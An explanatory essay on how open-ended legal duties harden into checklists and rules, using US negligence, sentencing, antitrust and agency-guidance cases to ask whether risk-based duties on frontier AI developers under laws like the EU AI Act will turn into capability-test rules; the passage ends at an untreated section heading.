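# How open-ended legal duties harden into checklists, and whether risk-based AI duties will become capability rules

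## What are rules, standards, capability triggers and risk triggers?

Legislators often state a duty in open terms. A statute may require an employer to keep a workplace reasonably safe, or a manufacturer to keep a risk at an acceptable level, without listing the steps to take. Agencies, industry groups and standards bodies then publish documents that do list steps, and firms, inspectors and courts may gradually start to treat the list as the law. This process is called hardening, and legal scholars also call it rulification. It changes what people must do without changing the text of the statute.

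Laws on advanced artificial intelligence contain open-ended duties like these. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could affect a whole society. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act, California's SB 53 (a state law on large AI developers) and the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 all call for risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined. Whoever chooses a method will find it easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how likely a disaster is, so a duty about the probability of catastrophe could in practice become a rule about test results.

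### A speed limit and a duty of care

A rule is a legal norm whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts. A legal standard is a legal norm whose content judges or officials work out afterwards, when they apply it to a case. Kaplow (1992) makes the same distinction in *Rules Versus Standards*.

Driving laws are the usual illustration of the difference between rules and standards. Korobkin (2000) explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* that under a 65 mph speed limit, which is a rule, a driver breaks the law by going faster, and no other circumstance matters. Under a duty to drive with reasonable care, which is a standard, a court has to consider the weather, the traffic and the state of the road, and then decide whether the driver was careful enough. Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, describes the difference as one of political responsibility. The legislature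 makes all the value judgments behind a rule, but with a standard it leaves some of them to be made "downstream on the streets or in the courtroom".

Rules and legal standards are the ends of a scale, and a norm can move along it. If courts now and then excuse a driver who was speeding a sick friend to the hospital, the speed limit is still a rule, though a less pure one. If they excuse speeders often and unpredictably, it has become something close to a legal standard. Korobkin's example of movement the other way is a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court holds that an apartment without heat fails the requirement. If a second court examines a similar apartment afresh and reaches the same result, the law is still a legal standard that judges happen to apply consistently. But if the second court relies on the earlier decision and holds that an unheated apartment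 is always uninhabitable, a small rule has formed inside the legal standard. Once such rulings also cover water, insects and leaking roofs, so that a list of facts settles every case, the courts have turned the open duty into something near a pure rule without any new legislation.

Rules and standards each have drawbacks. Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) credits rules with two virtues that legal writers have recognized since the nineteenth century: they restrain officials who might decide on improper grounds, and they let people know in advance how the law will treat them. Rules are also easy to check, since an adjudicator only has to find out whether the triggering facts are present. But they fit their purpose poorly. Kennedy gives the example of lawmakers who want to protect people too immature to make binding choices, and who set the age of majority at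 21. The rule will miss some immature adults and restrict some mature teenagers. An official who assessed each person's maturity directly could in principle avoid both errors, but nobody could predict the official's decision, and a biased official could hide the bias. Anyone who prefers the age limit has judged its arbitrariness to be less serious than the official's.

A rule can also go out of date. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year but well worth it the next. A duty to take cost-justified precautions covers both years without amendment, while a rule that excuses manufacturers from installing the device is right only in the first year.

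That consideration matters a lot in AI, where both the products and the safety techniques change within months. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the trade-off to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They contrast a principle, such as that these systems should be safe and secure, with a requirement to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close oversight, and expecting more rules later. Their advice rests on contestable assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that policymakers will choose when to tighten a requirement, but duties can harden without anyone making that choice.

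### Two ways to restrict an AI model

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from contributing to a catastrophe, such as an attack with an engineered virus. It could ban the release of a model if the yearly probability of a catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000. Or it could ban the release of a model that passes test X unless the model has safeguards Y. Test X might be a set of laboratory problems that usually only a trained virologist can solve, so passing it would indicate a dangerous capability. Safeguards Y might be filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens.

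The 1-in-10,000 duty is a risk-based duty, a requirement that depends on the probability and severity of harm. Its trigger, the fact that makes the requirement apply, is a level of risk. The test-X version is a capability rule, triggered by what the model can do, as measured by a test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the same distinction between risk thresholds, which limit how much estimated risk is acceptable, and capability thresholds, which are predefined abilities at which a developer must add safety measures.

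A capability is only a proxy for risk. As Koessler and colleagues note, the danger also depends on how many malicious people would use the model, how competent and determined they are, and how well society has prepared. The test-X rule therefore has the same defect as the age of majority. It would restrict a model that passes the test even if only ten vetted researchers can use it, but not one that narrowly fails even if millions of people can connect it to software that makes up for the weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's performance alone does not reveal some risks, such as those to fundamental rights.

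Most frontier AI developers use capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they refer directly to the harm that society cares about. But they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

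### Why a number does not make the duty a rule

A figure makes a norm predictable only if people agree on how to measure the quantity. Waldron's example is the clause of the US Constitution that sets a minimum age of 35 for the president. He writes that the number is typical of a rule, and so is the clear public method of checking it: governments issue birth certificates, and everyone counts years in the same way. The 1-in-10,000 duty contains a figure, as a speed limit does, and a model is either above it or below it, but no comparable method exists for measuring the probability of an AI catastrophe.

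Two competent assessors applying the duty to the same model must first decide which event to measure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares the problem to a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain, which could mean that it rained on 40 percent of similar days in the past or that it will rain for 40 percent of the day. With AI, the chance that a single interaction causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that at least one does so within a year is large. If each conversation with a model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a catastrophe, and users held a billion conversations a year, the yearly probability would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

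The word "yearly" settles that point, but the assessors may still disagree on others. One may count every catastrophe in which the model plays a part, while the other counts only those that would not have happened without it. They may also differ on how many deaths make a catastrophe, or on whether to include the chance that someone steals a copy of the model and removes its safeguards.

Then there is the evidence. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind lawmakers have in mind, so the assessors have no failures to count. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a frequentist, who reads probabilities off observed frequencies, may give a never-observed event a probability of zero, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and updates it, will arrive at something higher. Three years without a catastrophe are enough to show how far apart the answers can be:

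- The observed frequency is zero, well within the limit.
- A Bayesian who began by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely would now estimate (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20 percent.
- An assessor who prefers to err on the side of caution, and so reports the upper 95 percent confidence bound, would arrive at 63 percent, because a yearly risk that high would still leave a 5 percent chance of three quiet years in a row.

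All of these people have done the arithmetic correctly. Observation alone would take about 30,000 uneventful years to bring the cautious assessor's figure below 1 in 10,000. Real assessors would use much more evidence, including attack scenarios, tests and expert opinion, but each of these involves further choices.

Expert estimates do not settle whether a model exceeds the limit in the example. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two prominent AI researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts in three rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses,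 within five years under business as usual. Spread evenly, 10 percent over five years is about 2 percent a year, roughly 200 times the limit. But these estimates cover AI as a whole, so a developer could accept any of them and still argue that its own model adds a risk of less than 1 in 10,000.

The developer has an interest in arguing that way. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives a convenient answer. A company that takes the frequentist view also has a reason to collect less data, because unrecorded harms count as zero. The 1-in-10,000 duty therefore works like a legal standard, because a regulator who objected would have to show that the company's method was unreasonable, and a court would decide that much as it decides whether a driver was careless.

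Lawmakers could make it a rule by prescribing the method along with the number. What triggers a requirement is separate from how far lawmakers settle its content in advance, so the example has four possible versions.

| Trigger | Content settled in advance | Content left to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No release if the yearly probability, calculated by a prescribed formula from prescribed data, exceeds 1 in 10,000 | No release if the yearly probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
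| Capability | No release of a model that passes test X without safeguards Y | No release of a model with dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards |

The version with a prescribed formula would be checkable, but only as good as the formula, and the field has not agreed on one. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modeling. They note that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to connect the two rows of the table by deriving capability thresholds from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, but for biological weapons it still lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model would help an attacker at each stage.

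### Guidance, safe harbors, codes and harmonised standards

Four kinds of document commonly translate an open duty into things to do.

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets or will apply the law, and it does not formally bind those it addresses. An AI regulator might announce that it will look first at the results of test X when judging whether a developer has met the 1-in-10,000 duty.

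A safe harbor is a provision that treats anyone who does certain listed things as having complied. If the statute had a safe harbor for running test X and installing safeguards Y, a developer that did both would have met the duty even if an assessor later put the yearly probability at 1 in 1,000.

A code of practice, written by or with industry and experts, sets out ways to meet a statutory duty. The main example in AI law is the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

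A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request. EU law gives the standard legal effect, and a firm that follows it can gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that the firm complies unless someone shows otherwise.

### Three tests of hardening

Formally, a firm can usually ignore such a document and meet the duty another way. Three tests help to sort the evidence on whether it can do so in practice.

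A voluntary list becomes a requirement in practice when regulators treat departing from it as a breach. Suppose a developer skips test X and instead sends the regulator its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The list is still advice if officials weigh the estimate on its merits, but they are treating it as a requirement if they open an investigation because the test result is missing, even if the list is officially voluntary.

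Suppose a list requires developers to run test X and install safeguards Y. One developer does both but knows from its own research about a danger that the test does not cover. If the regulator can still penalize the release, the list is a minimum and the open-ended duty still applies. If the regulator closes the case once it has seen the test result and the safeguards, the list has replaced the duty.

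Another test is whether any firm still complies by a different route, since a statute may allow alternatives that no firm uses. This test needs more care than the other two, because firms may all follow a list only for being the best or cheapest method. Uniform behavior is better evidence of hardening when firms gave up a workable alternative because they feared having to defend it.

A duty has hardened completely when the answers are yes, yes and no. Mixed answers are also possible. If departing from the list counts as a breach but following it is not enough, firms must meet both the list and the open duty. If following the list is enough but officials still accept other methods, the list is optional, though cautious firms will tend to follow it. In the running example, the duty would have hardened completely if developers, inspectors and courts all applied the test-X rule and nobody still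 calculated whether the probability was above 1 in 10,000.

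## Why do open-ended duties turn into checklists?

In an early example of hardening, *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the U.S. Supreme Court turned the duty of reasonable care into a fixed instruction for drivers at railway crossings. The Court largely withdrew the instruction seven years later.

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck toward a railroad crossing in daylight, and a railway building hid the line to the north. He slowed to five or six miles an hour and drove on, and a train going at least 60 miles an hour killed him. His widow sued the railroad, arguing that he had no practical view past the building until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. She won at trial, but Holmes reversed the judgment. He accepted that juries usually decide whether someone took due care, but he thought that when a standard of conduct is clear, "it should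 be laid down once for all by the Courts". He held that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and get out of the vehicle, although he added that stopping and looking would usually be enough.

*Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934) reached the U.S. Supreme Court after John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had lost in two lower courts. He had stopped his truck at a railroad crossing and looked north, but a string of box cars on the nearest track blocked his view. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train hit him on the next track. The trial judge ruled that Pokora had been careless instead of letting the jury decide, and the appeals court agreed, relying on *Goodman*. Holmes had qualified his instruction in *Goodman* and had not needed it to decide that case, but the appeals court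 treated it as enough to rule against a driver in a different situation.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained why the instruction failed. Drivers rarely get out to look for trains, and doing so is often useless. A train going 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so one that was out of sight when the driver looked may arrive just as he gets the truck onto the track. If Pokora had left his truck near the curb, the walk back would have been so long that his observations would have been worthless. Getting out can also be dangerous, since the railroad might have pushed the box cars into the truck if he had left it on the first track.

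Cardozo concluded that courts should be cautious about turning standards of behavior into rules of law, especially where they have no experience to draw on. He sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether Pokora had been careful enough. But he did not overrule *Goodman*, because he thought the result was correct: Goodman had 18 feet of clear space in which he could have seen the train. He also did not decide whether drivers must always stop at a crossing. Courts in Pennsylvania and some other states required them to stop however clear the tracks were, while most courts said it depended on the circumstances.

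### When a rule is cheaper

Holmes wanted to settle the question once, and Kaplow's 1992 article gives an economic model of when that is worthwhile. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to investigate the conduct and work out the right answers in advance. A standard leaves that work to the people who apply it, who have to do it for each case. Most applications never reach a court. For example, a company applies the law when it decides, often with a lawyer's help, whether it may release a product.

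Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply each time, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply each time. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 20 + 5*n*. The totals are equal when *n* is 20, and after that the rule is cheaper.

| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 520 |

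Under this model, rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case, such as highway driving, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. A duty that binds only a handful of frontier AI developers might seem poorly suited to a rule, based on their number alone.

These figures don't include the cost of mistakes. If the rule's errors cost an average of 3 more per application than the standard's, each use of the rule costs 4 in total, and the break-even point rises from 20 applications to 80. If the extra errors cost 4 or more, the rule never breaks even. Cardozo made this kind of objection to the duty to get out and look, which was easy for a judge to apply but gave the wrong answer for drivers like Pokora.

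The same arithmetic can explain why a duty that starts as a standard changes later. A legislature that expects five applications is right to choose the standard. If it later turns out that a hundred more are coming, someone, not necessarily the legislature, could save money by writing a list. Suppose the list costs 80 to write and reduces the cost of each application from 5 to 1. It pays for itself after 20 further uses. Kaplow points out that a court's precedent can have the same effect, since people in later cases can rely on the answer without working it out again.

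Whether a list gets written also depends on who would pay for it. Suppose ten companies each expect to make ten decisions under the duty. A company that wrote its own list would save 40, less than the list's cost of 80. A law firm that advised three of the companies could save its clients 120, and a regulator or trade association that wrote for all ten could save them 400. Shared lists are therefore likely to come from organizations that deal with many companies. But those organizations may not suffer if the list fits badly. A crude list still makes a regulator's job easier, even if it forces some companies to take useless precautions or omits a danger to the public.

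### Why firms ask for detail

Under an open-ended duty, a firm has to decide what is reasonable before it knows what will happen, and an official or a court may judge that decision after something has gone wrong. A precaution that seemed excessive beforehand can seem obviously necessary in hindsight.

Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, analyzed the consequences of relying on broad duties instead of detailed rules in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). The Financial Services Authority, then the United Kingdom's financial regulator, was promoting this approach at the time. One of its principles required firms to pay due regard to the interests of their customers and treat them fairly. In theory, every bank and insurer could work out for itself how to do that.

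One of Black's paradoxes is that this freedom can make firms behave cautiously and alike. A firm that does not know how the regulator will later interpret "fairly" has reason to copy its competitors or ask the regulator for more detail. The regulator has reason to answer because it wants firms to comply. It may publish guidance, examples of good and poor practice, or letters to chief executives, and nervous firms treat all of these as requirements. Something similar happened with the fairness principle. The principle remained a single sentence, but the Financial Services Authority followed it with six outcomes that firms should achieve for consumers, and then with deadlines for showing that they were achieving them.

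Another of Black's paradoxes is that strict enforcement of a broad principle can destroy the flexibility the principle was supposed to provide. Firms have little reason to take the principle seriously if the regulator never penalizes anyone for breaching it. But if the regulator penalizes firms for conduct they could reasonably have thought acceptable, the rest of the industry will demand rules that specify what is allowed.

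Firms differ in whether they want a checklist, though. A small firm without a compliance department may welcome one because it cannot afford to design its own approach. A firm with an unusual but effective method has reason to oppose one, since it would have to either abandon the method or keep defending it. Large firms may support a list that describes what they already do. So when an industry asks for certainty, its members may still disagree about what the list should contain and whether there should be one.

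### Lawyers, auditors and regulators

Lawyers and auditors need something they can check. Under the imaginary 1-in-10,000 duty, a developer's lawyer could not confidently say that a model complied, since competent assessors may disagree so widely. But if the regulator's published guidance recommends test X and safeguards Y, the lawyer can check whether the developer ran the test and installed the safeguards. If a catastrophe happened, the lawyer could also defend advice based on that guidance more easily than a personal judgment about probability.

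Auditors have a similar problem, since auditing means comparing what a company did with some criterion. An auditor can verify from records that a company completed a particular test on 3 March. To decide whether the company's risk is acceptable, the auditor must either repeat the whole assessment or trust the company's own. Auditors are therefore likely to concentrate on whether the company followed a procedure. The company then has reason to spend its effort on whatever the auditor will look at, and a danger that no item on the checklist covers may get little attention.

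A regulator needs many inspectors to make consistent decisions. If one inspector rejects a safety case that another would accept, the rejected firm will complain of unfair treatment. A checklist reduces such disagreements and lets the agency use inspectors who could not do a full risk assessment. It also makes violations easier to prove, because showing that a test report is missing is simpler than showing that a company's estimate of a small probability was unreasonable.

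Regulators also have a reason not to issue checklists, because a firm that has completed every item will argue that it has done enough. An agency that wants to keep its discretion may therefore describe its list as illustrative, and in the United States it also has to consider case law on when guidance becomes binding. But that label does not help a firm decide whether to risk doing something that isn't on the list.

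### Why judges make rules for themselves

Judges have no clients to reassure, but they may still turn a standard into rules because they find discretion a burden. Schauer (2005), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, argued that people often feel this way when they have many options and little guidance on how to choose, and may prefer to have fewer. Judges and officials applying a standard narrow their options by borrowing rules from elsewhere, adopting rules to limit their own decisions, or "filling decisional voids with three- and four-part tests". On this account, standards can harden without pressure from firms.

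Peat (2019), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Interpretation of Standards*, applied the idea to the European Court of Human Rights. The court interprets very broad rights, and it often asks whether European states have reached a consensus on the issue. After studying 461 Grand Chamber judgments, Peat concluded that the court does this partly in reaction to the tyranny of choice. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove from judgments, which record the reasons judges gave and not how they felt about having to choose. Judges might also look for a consensus because governments are more likely to accept a ruling that matches what most of them already do.

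A standard can also harden without anyone intending it. As with the rulings on unheated apartments, each decision becomes an example that later courts have to follow. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) contrasts this natural accumulation of precedents with the deliberate rule-making that Schauer emphasizes. Its example is a theme park sign saying that visitors must be "mature enough" to go on a ride. Even though the sign stays the same, people can begin to predict the next decision if a 12-year-old has been turned away and a similar 13-year-old admitted.

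Precedents can only accumulate if decision-makers give reasons, as American criminal sentencing illustrates. *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* (Covey, 2016) describes how, for much of the country's history, judges could choose almost any sentence up to the maximum in the statute. In the early 1970s Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, complained that judges gave contradictory weight to the same facts, such as a guilty plea, and did not have to explain their sentences. Individual judges may well have had rules of thumb, but these did not combine into a shared list. Congress had to create one through a 1984 law that set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines.

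One study that Covey cites found that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 percent before the sentencing guidelines to 11 percent in their early years. But other research found that racial disparities grew under them. Covey concludes that there is no clear proof that federal sentences became less disparate overall.

### Why rules soften, and why that is harder

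Schauer argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that people who apply a standard make it more rule-like, while people who apply a rule soften it when it would produce a bad result. After enough cases the two may look much the same, so a legislature's choice between them would matter less than lawyers usually assume. Covey also finds that rules and standards tend to converge in practice, and he discusses four ways this happens: enforcement discretion, precedent, interpretation and exceptions. Police officers use enforcement discretion, for example, when they ignore drivers going two miles an hour over the limit, which softens the rule without involving a court.

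US antitrust law has been moving from rules toward standards for decades. Under a "per se" rule, certain agreements are illegal whatever their effects. Under the "rule of reason", which is a standard despite its name, a court weighs an agreement's effects on competition. *Rules Versus Standards in Antitrust Adjudication* (Crane, 2007) described a "creeping transition from rules to standards" and attributed it to the rise of flexible technical expertise as antitrust became less political. That same year, the Supreme Court abandoned an almost century-old per se ban on agreements that set minimum resale prices and told courts to assess their effects case by case. Sentencing has also moved partly back toward standards since the Court made the federal guidelines advisory in 2005.

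But courts can turn a standard into a rule more easily than they can turn a rule into a standard. Coenen compares the "mature enough" sign with one that requires riders to be at least five feet tall. A lower court can make the height rule more specific without contradicting it, for example by holding that shoes count toward a rider's height. But if the court admits a mature rider who is four feet eleven, it allows something the rule prohibits and has to explain why a rule that looks absolute contains an exception. A court that makes a standard more specific doesn't have to explain an exception, because the standard left the matter open.

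The railway cases fit this pattern. The federal appeals court applied Holmes's instruction to Pokora even though it served him badly, and the instruction was limited only when his case reached the Supreme Court, the third court to hear it. An inspector with an official list is in a similar position to the appeals court. Adding a question needs little justification, but excusing a firm from an item means explaining why the agency's own advice does not apply. This makes complete convergence unlikely, at least in the short term. Rules do soften, but often only after someone with enough authority decides that they have failed.

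### Rules against rulification

A higher court that wants to keep a standard open can forbid lower courts to turn it into rules. Coenen calls this a "rule against rulification". He calls a standard permissive if lower courts may develop it into rules, and mandatory if they must apply it afresh in every case.

His main example is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a police dog. US police may search a car if they have probable cause, which the Supreme Court had defined as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. A dog had signaled that it smelled drugs in the defendant's car. Florida's highest court held that this was not enough unless the state produced a set of documents and other evidence:

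- the dog's training and certification records, with an explanation of what they meant;
- records of its performance in the field, including alerts that nobody had verified;
- evidence of the handling officer's training and experience.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision and called its method a "strict evidentiary checklist". The federal standard required judges to consider all the circumstances together, but under the Florida test, strong evidence of one kind could not make up for a gap in another.

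Such orders prevent the kind of misfit that defeated Pokora in the lower courts, and they make a standard less likely to go out of date. Coenen nevertheless thinks that the Supreme Court should be cautious about issuing them, partly because a ban on rules is itself a rigid rule. Such a ban settles for every later case whether detailed rules would work better, a question that a permissive standard leaves open, and it may stop the law from developing.

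The ban also prevents courts in different parts of the country from trying out different rules, so the Supreme Court can't see which work before it adopts any of them. A ban doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because courts that recite the same open test appear to apply the same law but can reach different results in similar cases. And it moves power from appeals courts to trial judges, because appeals courts can no longer supervise trial judges by giving them more specific rules. For these reasons, Coenen recommends that lower courts assume a standard is permissive unless the Supreme Court clearly states otherwise.

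Precedents will accumulate despite the Supreme Court's bans. Coenen accepts that some hardening is inevitable but argues that judges can control its speed. Suppose a judge lets a 13-year-old girl onto the ride. If the only reason is that the girl is a teenager, the decision creates a strong presumption in favor of all teenagers. If the reason is a combination of her age, size, demeanor and experience of theme parks, the decision gives much less guidance about the next child, and the standard hardens much more slowly.

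Coenen adds that legislatures could attach similar bans to their own statutes. But a ban on judges' rules would not stop firms, lawyers and auditors from writing their own checklists, and they would still have most of their reasons for doing so. Even in *Harris*, the Court left the police with something to check. It held that if a genuine organization has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a judge can presume that the dog's alert justifies a search, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

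## How does agency guidance come to bind?

In US federal law, an agency that wants to bind the public normally has to make a legislative rule. It publishes a proposal, invites and considers public comments, and issues a final text that has the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out this "notice and comment" procedure, exempts both kinds of guidance from it: policy statements, in which an agency says how it plans to use its discretion, and interpretive rules, in which it explains how it reads a statute or regulation.

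Agencies can issue guidance without consulting anyone because, in theory, it does not bind. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are also non-binding in theory. A firm that prefers another lawful method may propose it, and the agency should consider the proposal fairly. Courts have not fully settled whether this applies to interpretive rules as well as policy statements. But much of the practical detail is in guidance. Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), cites estimates that an agency's guidance can run to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations.

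The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, has twice explained how a document without legal force can work like a rule.

### A limit for moldy corn

Aflatoxins are poisons that certain molds produce on crops such as corn. They damage the liver and can cause cancer, but farmers cannot avoid them entirely. The Food and Drug Administration informally adopted an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for corn, although it could have set a formal limit, called a tolerance, through notice and comment. Producers could ship corn below the action level, but anyone who shipped corn above it risked enforcement.

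Two public interest groups and a consumer sued to make the FDA set a formal tolerance. According to an early appeal in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, the FDA had sometimes granted exemptions from its action level and had let producers blend contaminated corn with clean corn for animal feed. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, the Justice Department argued that for nearly 50 years the FDA had read the statute as allowing it to control such contaminants simply by choosing which cases to bring. In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that the statute did not require a tolerance, but it left the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the action level should have gone through notice and comment.

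The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the FDA should have used notice and comment to set its "action level" for aflatoxin in corn. The FDA had described the level in mandatory terms, as the point above which food counted as adulterated. Producers who wanted to exceed it had to obtain an exemption, which they would not have needed if the level had been only advice. By treating the level this way, the FDA had limited its own discretion as well as the producers'.

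Consumers brought the suit. Corn producers had little reason to object, because the number made clear what they could ship. Guidance can add to firms' duties, but it can also reduce protection for the public, much as a safe harbor can. Parrillo points out that an agency's promise to stay flexible does little for the public in such cases, because usually nobody representing the public takes part when the agency deals with an individual firm.

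### Nineteen pages on air pollution

Companies brought the challenge in the D.C. Circuit case *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required large sources of air pollution to get operating permits from state authorities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 45 days to object to a permit, and the state could not issue it if the EPA objected. A 1992 EPA regulation required permits to include "periodic monitoring" if the underlying emission standard did not already require periodic testing. For example, a permit had to add periodic monitoring if the standard required only a single test at start-up.

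In 1998 two senior EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document on periodic monitoring, which the agency posted on its website. They instructed state officials to review the monitoring in existing standards, even those that already required regular tests, and to add requirements wherever the monitoring seemed inadequate. State officials used the document in permit negotiations, where they insisted on instruments that measured chimney smoke continuously, even though some standards let a trained observer judge it by eye.

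The document said in its last paragraph that it was solely guidance and created no enforceable rights. The EPA had put the same disclaimer on all its guidance since 1991, and the court gave it little weight. In the court's view, guidance is "for all practical purposes" binding if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and states to believe that a permit will be invalid unless they comply. The EPA admitted that its position on reviewing existing standards was settled, and every state except perhaps Florida and Texas had followed it.

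The court concluded that the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 regulation, which it could not do without notice and comment. The change could be expensive, because a single test of chimney emissions might cost tens of thousands of dollars and a state might move a company from yearly to monthly tests.

The opinion also describes how detail builds up. Congress passes a broad statute, the agency adopts a regulation full of open-ended phrases, and one guidance document leads to another until a few words "may spawn hundreds of pages of text". The 1998 guidance included a six-point list for officials who wrote permits. By the following April, the EPA had drafted a technical reference document that turned the list into a complex flow chart.

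Lawsuits like these do little to restrain agencies. Few guidance documents ever reach a court, and Parrillo found that judges mostly look for mandatory wording, such as "shall" where the agency could have written "may". He found only one appeals court decision that clearly relied on officials' rigid behavior alone. Lawyers at the FDA and the EPA now take care to keep mandatory wording out of guidance, which helps the agencies win in court but does not make officials more willing to accept alternatives.

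### Why firms follow guidance

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied how guidance works outside the courts for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to other agencies' procedures. In 2016 and 2017 he interviewed 135 people, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. About half worked in industry, a quarter were career agency officials, and most of the rest came from unions and non-governmental organizations. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 were former agency officials. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, with the most attention to the EPA and the FDA. Parrillo started with well-connected contacts and asked each interviewee for more names, so his study can show how guidance works but not how often firms follow it.

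He found that firms often, though not always, have no practical choice but to follow guidance. The pressure is strongest when a firm needs the agency's permission before it can act. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the company may spend $100 million on studies before it applies. If it ignores the guidance on how to design those studies, it may learn only afterwards that the agency rejects its method. One former senior official said that the way to get approval is to find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". According to a trade association official, companies seeking approval almost always follow FDA guidance even when it is only a draft published for comment.

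Delay can be enough to make a firm comply. Carmakers need an EPA certificate before they can ship a new model, and a wait of a year or two would let a competitor get ahead, so they do what the certifying office tells them. Paper mills need EPA-supervised permits too, but a mill that applies on time can keep operating under its old permit until the new one arrives. A former senior EPA official said that mills push back relatively hard as a result. Pesticide makers follow the agency's advice closely until it registers their product. After that, they can turn down its requests because the EPA finds it hard to cancel a registration. These comparisons are persuasive because they involve the same agency but firms that differ in how much they need its permission.

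Banks depend on their regulators' goodwill because examiners visit them repeatedly. A bank can hardly comply with every banking rule all the time, so it wants examiners to treat its mistakes as honest ones, and following guidance helps earn that trust. A former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was only guidance. One bank chose not to resist when an examiner criticized it based on an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine.

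Banks do resist guidance if enough money is involved. One interviewee thought that a bank would not antagonize its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might for one worth $100 million. Many services that would help poor customers are worth the smaller amounts, so guidance meant to reduce banks' risks can keep banks from offering them.

Firms may exaggerate the danger of annoying an agency. Several people who deal with the FDA said its reviewers judge applications on the data, and one said reviewers would not know about a company's disputes with enforcement staff. But a company that expects retaliation has the same reason to follow guidance whether or not the agency would retaliate.

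The employees who handle guidance may also be reluctant to contest it. At drug and device companies they are usually regulatory affairs staff, who tend to have backgrounds in science or engineering. Coleen Klasmeier, a lawyer who used to work at the FDA, said that they see guidance as "the law" and regard a disagreement with the agency as a failure. Compliance departments have grown in many industries since 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage companies to build them, and their work often extends beyond legal duties to ethics and reputation. But the chief regulatory officer of one large device maker said that he sometimes asked to depart from guidance, using scientific arguments and not bringing lawyers.

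Finally, a firm may follow guidance to avoid an investigation. Suppose following it costs $1 million, while departing from it creates a 50 percent chance of an investigation that would cost $3 million to fight. The expected cost of departing is $1.5 million, so even a firm certain to win would follow the guidance. If the chance of an investigation were 5 percent, the expected cost would be only $150,000, and the same firm would save money by departing.

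Most employers covered by US workplace safety law are closer to the second position. By a common estimate, the responsible agency has only enough inspectors to visit each employer once every seventy years. It also has no power of advance approval comparable to the FDA's. Parrillo's interviewees thought guidance had less influence in workplace safety and in some kinds of consumer protection.

### Why officials seldom make exceptions

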